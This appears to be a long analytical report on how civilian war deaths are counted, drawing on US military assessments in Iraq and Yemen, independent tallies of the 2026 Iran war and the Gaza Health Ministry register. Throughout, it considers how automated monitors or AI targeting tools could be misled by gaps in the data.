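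Logs can also omit strikes. Shadle's *A Just War Analysis of Civilian Casualties in Iraq* describes a case in which coalition forces struck an area several times within an hour but logged only one strike. The coalition then recorded no casualties more than 50 metres from the logged strike.

Software could search a wider area, but in a heavily bombed city it would find too many strikes. The military rejected one of the largest claims of the war, from the Mosul Jadida district in March 2017, because without an exact time it couldn't tell which of the day's strikes was responsible. Unlike a trigger based on all deaths from coalition strikes, the hypothetical ten-death rule would require identifying the strike, because it covers only strikes that used one AI system.

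When assessors did obtain video, it often lasted only seconds or minutes. Aircrews had recorded it to assess battle damage, not to look for civilians. It rarely showed people inside buildings, under market awnings or behind smoke, and it usually ended before rescuers brought out the bodies. After a June 2016 strike on a man on a motorcycle, the military counted two injured civilians, both visible in the footage. Reporters who went to the site found that five civilians had died and four had been hurt, most of them out of the camera's view.

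Sometimes the outcome of a review depended on whether anyone could find the recording. An officer reviewing a February 2017 strike in Mosul had a few seconds of video that showed no casualties and was about to reject the report. After "several repeated attempts" he obtained more video, which showed that the blast had hit civilians. In another case, the military told the public that its "available information and the strike video" contained insufficient evidence of harm at a former fire station and a former bakery in Tabqa, Syria. It had no video of the first strike and only two minutes of the second, partly hidden by heat and smoke.

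Witnesses could fill these gaps, but the military rarely asked them. Among more than 1,300 cases, Hathaway and Khan found one in which officials visited the site and another in which they interviewed survivors or eyewitnesses. The military could also reject a detailed account over a small discrepancy. A witness to an April 2015 attack on an electricity substation in Mosul correctly described three strikes but got the timing of the third wrong and said that the third bomb had not exploded. The military rejected the report, and accepted 18 deaths only after Khan had visited the site and published her findings.

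The military may not count people as civilian casualties even when video shows their bodies. After a 2019 strike in Baghuz, Syria, an analyst wrote on a secure chat system, "We just dropped on 50 women and children." Central Command later counted 16 fighters and 4 civilians among the dead. It did not class another 60 dead as civilians, partly because women and children in ISIS sometimes fought. The unit that ordered the strike also assessed it. The Defense Department's 2023 instruction on civilian harm forbids this, which is an improvement if commands still have enough people to follow it.

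### What reporters found on the ground

Khan and another journalist, Anand Gopal, had already tested the official figures in The New York Times' *The Uncounted* (2017). Instead of starting from known civilian deaths, they tried to identify every airstrike in three areas of northern Iraq that ISIS had held. They found 103 and sent the dates and coordinates to the coalition's analysts to learn which strikes were the coalition's. Airwars called their work the first large, methodical ground survey of airstrikes in that war.

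The result depended partly on how close a coalition strike had to be to count as a match, but Khan and Gopal found a rate of about one in five whichever limit they used. With a limit of 600 metres, 15 of the 65 strikes (23 percent) had killed civilians, at least 54 in total. The coalition acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or one in 157, so the surveyed rate of one in five was 31 times as high.

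The 65 strikes were not a random sample. They came from three areas, where strikes may have been deadlier than in open country, and the loosest matches might include bombs from another air force. "One in five" is therefore an uncertain figure for Iraq as a whole, but these problems are unlikely to explain the large gap between it and the official rate. If the sample had been random, the margin of error would put the true rate between about 14 and 35 percent, and even 14 percent is more than 20 times the official rate.

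The official rate was also flawed because the coalition divided the number of strikes with confirmed civilian deaths by its total number of strikes, including thousands that nobody had checked. If a military carries out 1,000 strikes, checks 50 and finds civilian deaths in 10, reporting a rate of 1 percent assumes that none of the 950 unchecked strikes killed a civilian. Software reading the same files would make the same mistake if it treated blank entries as zeros.

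For the 2021 investigation, New York Times reporters visited the sites of 60 incidents that the military had accepted and about three dozen that it had rejected or not yet assessed. Civilian deaths at the sites were nearly double the number the military had acknowledged. The reporters left out the wives and children of ISIS fighters, whose details were hard to verify, so the gap may have been larger. The military counted 1,417 civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria, and the Times found hundreds of deaths in those countries and Afghanistan that the military had not counted.

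The causes of the deaths were different too, as the figures in Hathaway and Khan's article show.

| Measure | Military's accepted cases | Sites reporters visited |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the military had failed to detect civilians | About 20% | 37% |
| Cases in which it had mistaken civilians for fighters | 4% | 17% |
| Cases with children among the dead or injured | 27% | 62% |
| Share of casualties from secondary explosions, such as stored munitions | Nearly a third | Half |

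In more than half of the cases the military accepted, someone had walked or driven into view after the weapon was on its way, but these cases made up only 10 percent of the casualties it acknowledged. They are so common in the files because the camera was pointed at the target and recorded people arriving, but did not show families inside the building. A program that learned from these files how to prevent civilian deaths would therefore concentrate on passers-by and give too little weight to families indoors.

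The files also show pressure to produce forecasts that would permit strikes. In June 2015 the coalition bombed a car bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, after planners had forecast no civilian deaths. Explosives at the site destroyed much of the district and killed as many as 70 civilians. The military did not know that displaced families were living there. The US Air Force's chief of targets told investigators that staff had spent hours "working and reworking" the target so that the estimate would permit a strike, and that this was standard practice. In another case, planners saw three children on the roof of a house that they had listed as ISIS sleeping quarters. The next day they added the children to the estimate but relabelled the house as a weapons factory, which justified a higher level of harm.

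Reviews after the strikes rarely corrected such habits. Fewer than 12 percent of accepted cases led to a full investigation, and about a quarter included any further review, recommendation or lesson. A former senior official told Khan that people in the military "would almost never know" that they had misidentified a target.

The Pentagon replies to critics that outside groups may rely on incomplete or inaccurate press reports and lack its intelligence and planning data. That is a fair point about attribution, since only the military can say for certain which aircraft bombed which building. The argument is weaker for the number of dead, because the military's extra information was mostly about the target and not the people near it.

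### The 2025 count for Yemen

The Pentagon acknowledges killing 153 civilians and injuring 243 in 2025, compared with two killed in 2024, according to Al-Monitor (2026). All 153 died in three airstrikes in Yemen that April, during the US campaign against the Houthi movement. Three independent counts for the campaign are higher. Airwars found reports of at least 224 civilian deaths in public sources. The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026) gives the second count, by the Yemen Data Project. The third, by the Brown University research project Costs of War, draws on site visits by the Yemeni rights group Mwatana.

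| Count | What it covers | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Three strikes | 153 | 243 |
| Costs of War | The campaign | 208 | 341 |
| Airwars | The campaign | At least 224 | – |
| Yemen Data Project | The campaign | At least 238 | 467 |

The Pentagon's figure covers the whole world, but every death in it occurred in Yemen, so geography doesn't distort the comparison with Airwars. The two counts do cover different numbers of strikes. In February 2026, Central Command was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen. If those killed an average of five civilians each, the Pentagon's total would rise to 228 and match Airwars's. The gap may therefore reflect unfinished assessments more than disagreement about who died. The definitions also differ somewhat, because the Pentagon excludes people who lost civilian protection by taking part in the fighting.

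The delay is easier to measure than the undercount. The Department of War's figures cover assessments completed by February 1, 2026, nine to ten months after the strikes, and Congress received them in August. An oversight trigger set at ten deaths and tied to the figures' publication would have activated about 15 months after the campaign ended, even though one of the three strikes had killed 80 people. Some cases take far longer. The same report adds eight civilians who died in a January 2018 raid in Iraq and a teenage boy who died in a strike in Somalia that April.

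The military did not visit the three Yemeni sites or interview witnesses, because the area was contested. The assessors used intelligence, imagery and public sources, and still found large numbers of casualties. This suggests that assessors can identify mass casualties from a distance when outside evidence is strong, but it gives little indication of whether they would detect a strike that killed one family.

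Even the published figures could mislead software. For an attack on a migrant detention centre in Saada, the report's table lists 68 killed and 47 injured, but its text lists 47 killed and 68 injured. The report's total of 153 deaths matches only the table. A program that extracted deaths from the text would get 132. It would have to check that the individual figures add up to the total before using either one.

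A larger disagreement concerns people whom the Pentagon does not class as civilians. US forces killed more than 120 people in boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific in 2025, according to The Intercept. The Pentagon calls its targets "narco-terrorists" and counts none of the dead as civilians. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) describes the attacks as extrajudicial executions. Better video or strike logs would not settle this, because the two sides disagree about the status of the dead, not whether they died. A trigger that used the Pentagon's classification would record no civilian deaths from such attacks.

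### One investigation in Iran

In May 2026 Admiral Cooper of Central Command told senators that there was "one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions" that US forces had used in Iran. That investigation concerned the Minab school. The Intercept reports that by July Airwars had logged hundreds of incidents of civilian harm in the war. Central Command said at that time that it had no update.

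These numbers measure different things. One strike may use several munitions, and an incident in Airwars' records is an allegation with supporting evidence, not an official finding. Israel was also bombing Iran, so some incidents may not involve US weapons. An investigation is more formal than an assessment, so the military could have been assessing other reports without investigating them. But Cooper also said that the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The single investigation therefore shows how little the military was examining, and is not evidence that the other munitions spared civilians.

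By then, Central Command had reduced its civilian harm team from ten people to one. Suppose the team receives 300 reports of civilian harm from Iran, and each takes one person a week to assess. Ten people would finish in about seven months, while one person would need almost six years. Other units can help with assessments, but the backlog from Yemen makes a quick result unlikely.

An automated monitor could track the backlog of civilian harm reports and, for example, require an outside review when more than ten had been open for over six months. This rule would have applied to the 15 Yemeni incidents. The monitor would need only the date of each report and whether the case was closed, so it could work even when the death toll was disputed. A command could avoid the review by rejecting reports quickly, as often happened in the war against ISIS, so the rule would work only if someone independent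 also reopened a random sample of the rejected reports.

### The abandoned database

Even a backlog rule needs a single list of cases, which the military does not have. In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan of 133 actions to prevent, record and respond to civilian harm. One action was to create a shared data platform where every command would store reports and assessments in the same format. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reported in May that the department had not fully achieved any of the plan's 11 objectives by the September 2025 deadline.

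The Army had finished three of five planned test versions of the platform and meant to start using it on October 1, 2025, but stopped funding the project before then. The inspector general describes the platform as on schedule in early 2025 but also says that user testing had found it unusable, with serious problems in its data management and interfaces. Without the common record that the platform was meant to provide, software would have to combine memos, chat logs and spreadsheets from separate commands. It might count one incident twice if two commands had used different names for the same village.

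The commands also lack a common method. The inspector general found that the Joint Staff, which coordinates the services, had not set minimum standards for assessment cells, such as a list of questions to answer and sources to consult. If one cell searches Arabic social media and another checks only its own video, a lower count in the second cell's region may only reflect its narrower search.

Staff cuts made these problems worse. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which advises commands and was supposed to maintain the common record, went from about 40 people in January 2025 to 9 by the end of September. The committee overseeing the plan last met in December 2024. In February 2025, senior officials proposed shrinking or abolishing the programme. Many offices stopped work without waiting for a decision, and none had been made by April 2026.

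The inspector general recommended a plan to make sure the department complied with the laws on civilian casualties. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, answered that it already did, since it had appointed a responsible official and the center still had full-time staff. He saw no need for the plan and said reviews of the center and the wider policy were under way. The Joint Staff also rejected several of the findings. The inspector general replied that the law requires a working policy as well as an appointed official, and that the Joint Staff had supplied no new evidence. The inspector general has the stronger position on records, because appointing an official does not create a usable list of cases.

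### The AI assistant and its 97 percent

Before and during the cuts, the center was also working on an AI assistant. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) says that in an Army exercise called Scarlet Dragon, a pilot version cut the time for "validating civilian environment information" by 97 percent. This means checking data about the people, buildings and services around an operation. The department's account does not support the idea that the assistant investigates deaths, though The Intercept's description of the result as faster "civilian assessments" could suggest it.

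The center built the prototype by connecting its guidance and reference material to AskSage, an AI platform the Army already used. It then worked with a company to link the assistant to Maven. In the exercise, the civil affairs staff of an Army corps used the assistant to check information, and three other corps asked for access afterwards.

The department does not say how many items the staff checked, how long the work took before the 97 percent cut, or how many answers were right. Suppose the staff have 200 records of buildings, 10 of which are wrong. Checking them by hand takes 30 minutes each, or 100 hours in total, and a 97 percent cut reduces that to 3 hours. The saving is the same whether the assistant finds all 10 errors or approves every record. If it approves a record that wrongly lists a school as a warehouse, the mistake just reaches a commander sooner.

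An exercise is a good place to measure the assistant's accuracy because the organisers can plant the errors. They could relabel 20 schools as warehouses in the records, then count how many the assistant catches and how many real warehouses it flags by mistake. Staff without the assistant could check the same records for comparison. The time saved would then be worth reporting alongside the misses and false alarms.

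Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes Palantir software that works before a strike. It resembles the map checks proposed after Minab, but searches the military's no-strike list and any other data the user chooses. Because the list can be out of date, Palantir wants to add phone locations and recent photographs. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict thinks AI could help militaries reduce civilian casualties, but sees a tension between its speed and a thorough study of who lives near a target.

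AI might also help with assessments after strikes. Hathaway and Khan found that officers rejected reports because they couldn't locate a neighbourhood, didn't make a simple internet search or didn't know enough Arabic to understand a source. A language model could match different spellings of a place name and search thousands of local posts in minutes. It could also compare a report with several strike logs and flag coordinates that don't fit the description of the target. But for the Tabqa fire station, the military had no video to analyse. A model reading the same file would have reached the same finding of "insufficient evidence" sooner, unless it also gave weight to the photographs and videos of casualties that people had posted online.

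Researchers could test such a tool on the incidents whose sites the Times visited. They could give it the original reports, logs and video, withhold the reporters' findings, and see whether it identified more of the deaths than the military had. The test would be small, and if the tool used a model trained on internet text, the training data might already include those findings.

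## Independent recording of deaths in the 2026 Iran war

By May 2026 the US military had opened one civilian casualty investigation for its whole bombing campaign in Iran, so most of what outsiders know about the dead comes from other counts. Two human rights groups in exile published running national totals: HRANA, the news agency of the US-based Human Rights Activists in Iran (HRA), and Hengaw, a Kurdish organisation in Norway. Airwars builds a separate record of each incident. When a ceasefire began on April 8, Hengaw's total was more than twice HRANA's, but HRANA had counted far more civilians.

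### How a report becomes a recorded death

*The Sound of Explosions Did Not Stop*, a brief by HRA and Airwars on the first month of the war, describes how HRA records deaths. Staff collect videos, photographs and news reports and check them with contacts inside Iran. The contacts also send in reports, which staff check with other contacts or against public material. HRA counts a death only if at least two independent sources agree on key details such as the time, the place and what happened.

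The same details help staff spot duplicates. If a nurse in Karaj reports six deaths on one street, and a Telegram channel posts "more than five dead" for that street and hour, the two reports describe one incident, and staff should not count eleven deaths. According to HRANA's *Day 39 of U.S. and Israeli Attacks on Iran* (2026), when a source gives only "more than" a number, HRANA counts the number itself. HRANA also leaves out of its count official totals that it can't match to incidents. On April 7 the head of Tehran province's emergency services spoke of more than 700 deaths there. HRANA printed the statement but added nothing to its count, because it couldn't tell which of those deaths it had already counted.

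HRANA then classes each death as civilian, military or unclassified. Its *Day Nine of the U.S.-Israeli War on Iran* (2026) gives the usual reasons for leaving a death unclassified: missing identity documents, conflicting sources, or too little information about the person's role. Some of the unclassified people died near military sites, where both soldiers and nearby residents were at risk.

Hengaw attributes its figures to field documentation but doesn't explain in its final war report how it counted thousands of dead soldiers. It reported 3,910 military deaths in *At least 4,300 killed, including 390 civilians, in first ten days* (2026), 6,410 in *At least 7,300 killed in first 34 days of war* (2026) and 6,620 at the ceasefire. All three totals end in zero, so they look more like rounded estimates than counts from a list of names.

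Airwars publishes the most detail about individual incidents. A record can include victims' names and photographs, the alleged attacker, how precisely the location is known, and a minimum and maximum number of civilian deaths. For a strike in East Azerbaijan province on February 28, sources named eight dead militants and also mentioned between one and six "fatalities" without saying whether they were civilians. These might be some of the same eight militants, so Airwars lists 0 to 6 civilian deaths. It normally grades the evidence for an incident as "confirmed" when a military has accepted responsibility, "fair" when there are two or more credible sources, and "weak" when there is a single source. It has separate labels for incidents where sources blame different attackers and for reports it discounts because of later evidence.

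Recording deaths takes time. Airwars published its record of a September 1 US strike on a wedding within two days, but needed 18 days for a July strike that killed three members of one family. The wedding record lists five dead, all women and children, while the Iranian Red Crescent had reported four, according to *Iran war escalation raises concern over civilian death toll* (AlaaElDin and Singh, 2026). Even a careful record can contain errors. The English location line for the wedding puts the village in Isfahan, an inland province, while the Persian line correctly gives Hormozgan, on the coast. A program that matched reports by province could count the strike twice.

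### The tolls for the first forty days

Iran's Foundation of Martyrs and Veterans Affairs, the state body that supports the families of the war dead, announced 3,468 deaths, including 1,460 civilians, the news agency UNB reported. Iran's forensic chief gave a total of 3,375 without separating civilians from security forces, according to AP's *At least 3,375 people have been killed in US-Israel war on Iran* (2026). A third official figure, from the Health Ministry, was at least 2,362 civilian deaths, according to a UN update cited in *Civilian Casualties and Housing Damage in Iran* by the National Iranian American Council (NIAC). The last count in the table comes from Hengaw's *At least 7,650 killed in 40 days of war, including 1,030 civilians* (2026).

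| Source | Deaths up to | Total | Civilians | Military and security forces | Unclassified | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martyrs Foundation | April 8 | 3,468 | 1,460 | 2,008 (by subtraction) | – | 42% |
| Health Ministry | April 7 | – | 2,362 | – | – | – |
| HRANA | April 7 | 3,636 | 1,701 | 1,221 | 714 | 47–66% |
| Hengaw | April 8 | 7,650 | 1,030 | 6,620 | – | 13% |

HRANA's range depends on the 714 people whose status it could not establish. If all of them were fighters, the civilian share is 1,701 ÷ 3,636, or 47 percent. If all were civilians, it is (1,701 + 714) ÷ 3,636, or 66 percent. Excluding them gives 58 percent. Dividing HRANA's civilian count by its total therefore gives the lowest share its records allow, although it looks like a neutral average.

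The true civilian share could still be below 47 percent, because the range covers only deaths HRANA recorded. HRANA believes it missed many soldiers, since it mostly heard about senior officers and personnel in cities. Combining HRANA's 1,701 civilian deaths with Hengaw's 6,620 military deaths gives a civilian share of 20 percent. Using the Health Ministry's count of 2,362 civilian deaths instead gives 26 percent.

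A rule that paused an air campaign when civilians made up more than a third of the dead would take effect under the Martyrs Foundation's figures or HRANA's, but not under Hengaw's. A rule based on the number of civilian deaths would eventually take effect under all three. HRANA's count passed 1,000 civilian deaths on March 3, the fourth day of the war. Hengaw's count was 890 on April 2 and passed 1,000 by the ceasefire, at least 30 days after HRANA's.

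Counting incidents instead of deaths would make the disagreement worse. ACLED, an organisation that collects data on armed conflicts, sorted most of the civilian harm up to March 31 into roughly 190 cases. HRANA's *Between Missiles and Repression* reports 6,324 incidents up to April 8, of which 77 percent (about 4,870) harmed civilians or damaged civilian objects. The extra week explains little of the difference. The report probably includes far more minor damage, and recorders can count one night's bombing of a district as one incident or twenty.

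### Hengaw's extra soldiers and missing civilians

NIAC attributes Hengaw's high total to better documentation of military deaths, particularly in the Kurdish provinces, where Hengaw has strong networks. That can explain only part of the gap between Hengaw's count and HRANA's. Hengaw counted 1,630 military and security deaths in four western provinces. Without them, its total would still be 4,990, about four times HRANA's figure for the whole country.

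Different definitions may explain some of the rest. Hengaw's reports refer to "military personnel", "military and government forces" and "military and security personnel", so its military category probably includes police. An Airwars record from the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran lists eight people killed near a police headquarters in Tehran, including police officers. The law often treats police as civilians, so a recorder who counts them with the armed forces will report a lower civilian share of the same deaths.

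Hengaw's civilian count is almost certainly too low. By April 8 it had confirmed the identities of 48 pupils killed at a school in Minab, while the local prosecutor listed 120. Airwars has found independent sources for nearly all the prosecutor's names. Hengaw's count is 671 below HRANA's, and if Hengaw counted only the 48 pupils, the school accounts for 72 of that difference. Hengaw's figures for western Iran look more reliable. Officials counted 50 civilian deaths in Kermanshah, according to Rudaw's *50 civilians killed in Iran’s Kermanshah during Iran’s 40-day war*, and Hengaw counted 112 in Kermanshah and three neighbouring provinces combined.

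HRANA and Hengaw both oppose Iran's government, and DeCamp reports in *Iran Says Nearly Half of Iranians Killed by US-Israeli Bombing Campaign* that HRANA receives US funding. But HRANA counted more civilian deaths than the Martyrs Foundation while Hengaw counted fewer, so the groups' politics don't predict their figures. The figures probably depend more on whom each group could reach and whom it classed as military.

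### Did Iran hide its military losses?

A government under attack has reasons to publicise civilian deaths and keep quiet about military ones. Iran's figures for the 2025 war fit that pattern. Antiwar.com's *Rights Group* (2025) reports that a few days into the fighting, the government counted 224 deaths and said 90 percent were civilians. Shafaq News' *War toll in Iran* (2025) reports that the next month a government spokesperson put the toll at 1,062, including 276 civilians. The total rose by 838 but the number of civilians by only about 74, so the reported civilian share fell from 90 percent to 26 percent.

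Iran seems to have done something similar in 2026. On November 22 the head of the Martyrs Foundation said that the 2025 and 2026 wars had killed nearly 7,200 people (César, 2026, *623 niños entre los casi 7200 muertos*). Subtracting the 1,062 deaths from 2025 leaves about 6,100 for 2026, roughly 2,700 more than the foundation announced in April. The United States has bombed Iran again since the ceasefire, which accounts for some of the increase. But Iran's health minister reported 18 deaths from the attacks of September 1, part of the biggest exchange of fire in weeks, and it would take about 150 such nights to add 2,700. More likely, the April total left out many soldiers. This is an inference, because the foundation gave no breakdown, but the new official total is much closer to Hengaw's.

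The evidence that Iran inflated civilian deaths is weaker. Its final civilian count for 2025 was well below HRANA's 436, reported in JINHA's *Israel’s attacks kill 1,190 people in Iran, report says*. In 2026 the Martyrs Foundation's civilian count was again below HRANA's. The Health Ministry's count of 2,362 is harder to judge. It would mean that 68 percent of the 3,468 dead counted by the foundation were civilians, but one of the two bodies may have used a broader definition or counted different people.

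A state can also miss deaths without meaning to hide them. The foundation's early figure of 1,230 covered only people who had "been buried so far", according to IranWire's *Iran’s Martyr Foundation Reports 1,230 War Dead* (2026). Airwars records that after the 2025 war, the family of an Afghan caretaker killed in Tehran told reporters the foundation had not yet issued a martyr's certificate for him. If the official count depends on these certificates, it may miss refugees.

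Official figures for the number of children killed also differ. The foundation counted 623 in the two wars. A day earlier, the head of the Iranian Red Crescent had said that at least 428 children were killed in the same wars, according to Press TV's *428 children killed in US, Israeli attacks on Iran* (2026).

### The internet shutdown and uneven coverage

HRANA and Hengaw depend on people in Iran who can send information out. During the war, internet connectivity fell to about 1 percent of its normal level, and calls from abroad rarely got through. The authorities also arrested people for sending images abroad. HRANA's deputy director said "it's impossible to document it at the same pace" as the strikes (AFP, *Iran’s true casualty figures unknown as internet blackout hampers monitors*, 2026). The Health Ministry published no full update between March 8 and AFP's report on March 24.

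Outside observers also could not quickly check reports of destroyed houses against satellite images because, according to NIAC, the company Planet Labs delayed its images of Iran by two weeks.

Research on other wars suggests which deaths go unreported in such conditions. *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (Nils Weidmann, 2016) compared news-based data on violence in Afghanistan with the US military's incident records. Attacks in areas with mobile phone coverage were more likely to reach the news. Anyone who used only the news data could conclude that phones increase violence, even though part of the apparent increase came from more reporting.

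Megan Price and Patrick Ball (2014) studied bias in casualty records from Iraq and Syria in *Big Data, Selection Bias, and the Statistical Patterns of Mortality in Conflict*. In Iraq, attacks with many victims had more sources than killings of one or two people. For the Syrian province of Hama, they compared recorded killings with capture-recapture estimates that included unrecorded deaths. The estimates showed a surge in killings that was much less visible in the records. A count can stay fairly level through the worst weeks if recorders lose their contacts as killings increase.

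Records of the Iran war may have the same biases. Tehran province accounts for 45 percent of HRA's incidents. It was a main target, but it was also the only place where AFP's journalists could confirm damage to civilian buildings, so the records alone can't show how much of that share reflects heavier bombing and how much reflects easier recording. HRA and Airwars report at least twelve strikes by March 20 that each reportedly killed ten or more civilians, and they consider even this a likely undercount. Strikes that killed one or two people in a village probably went unrecorded more often.

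A trigger for single attacks with many victims would suffer less from these biases than one that adds up deaths across the country. But it would miss harm spread across many smaller attacks. A hundred strikes that each kill two civilians cause more deaths than Minab, and none would reach a threshold of ten.

### Two air forces in one campaign

Neither the United States nor Israel has published a systematic account of its strikes, and they use many of the same munitions. Recorders therefore often know that an airstrike killed someone but not which country carried it out. Mahyar Zangeneh, an 11-year-old boy, died on February 28 when a strike hit his school in Abyek. Airwars first filed his death under the kind of code it uses for Israeli strikes, then changed the code, and now describes an alleged "U.S./Israeli strike".

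More evidence doesn't always settle the question. On the same day, missiles hit a sports hall and homes in the southern city of Lamerd. Airwars lists 21 to 23 civilian deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Airwars Lists 21 to 23 Civilian Deaths in Disputed Iran Strike* (2026), and attributes the damage to a new American weapon, the Precision Strike Missile. Six weapons experts consulted by the Associated Press also favoured that explanation. US Central Command denies striking anywhere within 30 miles of Lamerd that day and says a video looks consistent with an Iranian cruise missile. Israel says it did not strike that far south. The death toll varies by only two, but a ten-death rule for US systems would be triggered only if it relied on the experts rather than Central Command.

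Sometimes even the cause of a death is unclear. Airwars reports that two children in Tabriz died in June 2025 from shrapnel, allegedly from a downed Israeli drone. A coder has to decide whether to attribute their deaths to Israel or to whoever shot the drone down.

One way around the problem would be to count deaths from the joint campaign against both partners. A US targeting system might then pause because of an Israeli strike it had no part in, which the Pentagon would surely resist. But the partners know which strikes were theirs, and this rule would give them a reason to disclose that.

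### Fewer deaths or fewer reports?

Suppose 100 people die on Monday and a recorder documents 30 of the deaths, a reporting fraction of 30 percent. If it documents 10 on Tuesday, deaths may have fallen by two thirds, or another 100 people may have died while the reporting fraction fell to 10 percent. A monitor that receives only the recorded deaths can't distinguish between these two cases.

HRANA's daily reports from the first full week of March show how misleading the recorded deaths can be.

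| Date | Attacks recorded | New civilian deaths | New deaths of unknown status |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 5 | 170 | 9 | 17 |
| March 6 | 664 | 4 | 2 |
| March 7 | 485 | 33 | 1 |
| March 8 | 752 | 0 | 33 |

Recorded attacks almost quadrupled on March 6, while recorded deaths fell from 26 to 6. The bombs may have hit empty bases, or HRANA's contacts may have heard explosions without learning who had died. On March 8, the day with the most attacks, a trigger that counted only deaths of confirmed civilians would have registered none.

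Late reports also distort the trend. Between March 2 and March 3, HRANA's civilian total rose from 742 to 1,097, though it listed only 15 new civilian deaths for the day. Most of the other 340 people had presumably died earlier. Software that treated the change in the total as a daily death toll would have attributed 355 civilian deaths to March 3.

On April 2, two missiles hit a bridge under construction in Karaj. HRANA's report for that day mentions the attack but lists no civilian deaths anywhere in Iran. According to NIAC, the attack killed eight people, whom a local official described as civilians celebrating a holiday below the bridge. Software set to lift a restriction after a day with no civilian deaths in HRANA's report would have lifted it that evening.

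A monitor also cannot safely keep a running total by adding up published figures. HRANA had counted 1,205 civilians killed by March 8, and HRA later put the toll for March 9 alone at 252 or more. Those figures add up to at least 1,457, but HRA's total up to March 23 was 1,443. Its staff may have merged duplicates or reclassified some of the dead. A monitor would need the list of incidents behind each total and a record of every change.

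To interpret a drop in reported deaths, a monitor also needs a measure of how much reporting is going on. Recorders could publish how many of their regular contacts answered each day, without identifying them. Suppose 48 of 60 contacts answer on Monday and report 24 deaths, and 12 answer on Tuesday and report 6. The number of deaths reported per responding contact hasn't changed, which would strongly suggest that the total fell because fewer contacts answered. Multiplying Tuesday's figure by four still wouldn't be justified, because the people who stopped answering may live where the bombs fell.

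A separate measure of the bombing would help too, because HRANA's attack counts come partly from the same contacts as its death counts, and both can fall when the phones fail. The attackers' strike logs don't depend on those contacts, and satellite radar can detect collapsed buildings without anyone on the ground. If strikes continue at the same rate while reports of deaths stop, the monitor should treat the number of deaths as unknown and keep any restriction in place until the reports resume.

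Recording the deaths independently could take a long time. HRA released its full report on the war on May 18 (The National, 2026). The report raised the number of children killed from 254 to 307 but left the total at 3,636, so after nearly six weeks HRA's staff had apparently learned more about the people on their list but added nobody to it. The killing of protesters in January 2026, also under an internet blackout, has been even harder to document. Estimates from outside Iran ranged from 7,000 to 35,000 deaths, and in November Amnesty International still could not give its own figure, according to Al-Monitor's *US-Israeli war created 'horrific' situation for Iranians* (2026).

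## Estimating the dead in Gaza from registers, overlapping lists and surveys

Gaza has a central register of deaths, whereas recorders of the Iran war had to build their counts from scattered reports. The Health Ministry, part of the territory's Hamas-run government, has kept the register throughout the war that began on October 7, 2023. The official toll had reached 74,812 by December 5, 2026, according to *Gaza death toll surges to 74,812 since onset of Israeli aggression*, a report by the Palestinian news agency WAFA. Two research teams have estimated how many deaths the ministry missed in the first part of the war, one by comparing lists of names and the other by interviewing households. Their central estimates imply that the ministry had recorded between 59 and 65 percent of violent deaths.

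### How the ministry counts

When a body reaches a public hospital, staff enter the person's name and identity number in a database, and the hospital sends the data to the ministry's central registry every day. Private hospitals have 24 hours to send in a form, Al-Monitor (2024) reports. If nobody can identify a body, staff give it a number and photograph any marks that relatives might recognise.

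Identity numbers make this register easier to check than most wartime counts. Every Palestinian has one, so two entries with the same number refer to the same person even if the names are spelled differently. Israel administers the population registry that issues the numbers, according to Saudi Gazette's *Gaza health ministry denies manipulating death toll figures* (2025), which reprints a BBC report. Israel could therefore look up the names on the ministry's lists.

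The system lost much of its capacity in the first months of the war, when many hospitals shut down. By April 2024, only three of the eight hospitals responsible for collating deaths were still sending data, according to the Wikipedia article *Gaza Health Ministry*. The ministry filled the gap with deaths from media reports, which at one point made up 15,070 entries, or 46 percent of its total. *Counting the dead in Gaza* (Khatib, McKee and Yusuf, 2024) reports that 30 percent of the 35,091 deaths recorded by May 10, 2024, were still unidentified on that date.

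In January 2024 the ministry also opened an online form where relatives can report a death and say whether a hospital received the body. If one did, the ministry adds the name and subtracts one from its tally of unidentified bodies, according to ReliefWeb. Without that subtraction, it would count the same death twice.

The ministry had stopped using media reports by December 2024. Its list of March 23, 2025 had 50,021 names, of which 38,952 came from hospitals and morgues and 11,069 from relatives. In *Assessing the Gaza Death Toll After Eighteen Months of War*, a study for the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, Gabriel Epstein found that 99.95 percent of the entries had a full name, age, sex, birth date and valid identity number. In April 2024, more than 17 percent of entries had been incomplete.

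Late reports distort the ministry's daily totals, as they did HRANA's in Iran. In February 2025 the ministry published deaths by the month they occurred. These figures showed more deaths in the first three months than the daily reports had, and fewer in the following months, because staff had not added many of the early deaths until later.

### Criticisms of the register

Between June 2024 and March 2025 the ministry removed about 4,000 entries from its lists, and Epstein found that it had restored only 241. In some cases it had probably just replaced a placeholder identity number with the real one. Other entries were mistakes, including people who had died of natural causes or were in Israeli prisons, and some Gazans complained that the ministry had listed them as dead. Until October 2024 the ministry added relatives' reports without review, but a judicial committee now examines them.

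HonestReporting, a pro-Israel media watchdog, saw the removals as evidence of "deliberate manipulation". The economist Michael Spagat, who has studied the lists and led the household survey in Gaza, called them "a big clean-up operation". Spagat's account is better supported, because the changes slightly raised the share of adult men on the list. Someone who had padded the list to exaggerate the deaths of women and children would have expected the reverse. But Epstein is right that the ministry published thousands of unchecked entries for months, while new deaths kept the total rising and hid the corrections.

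Stricter review can also wrongly exclude people who were killed. Spagat (2025) writes that the ministry removed from its list hundreds of children for whom social media provided strong evidence of a violent death.

Another criticism, from the London think tank the Henry Jackson Society (2025), is that the share of women and children among the dead was far below the 70 percent that Hamas claimed. The think tank is correct, since women and children make up 51 percent of the ministry's own March 2025 list. Part of the confusion comes from a second Hamas-run body, the Government Media Office, which publishes death figures although it has no system for collecting them. On the same day in March, it gave the same total as the ministry but counted 4,916 more women and children and 4,916 fewer men. The United Nations repeated the media office's figures for months, and news outlets often attributed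 them to the ministry. An automated monitor that collected "Gaza government figures" could easily have mixed the two bodies' figures.

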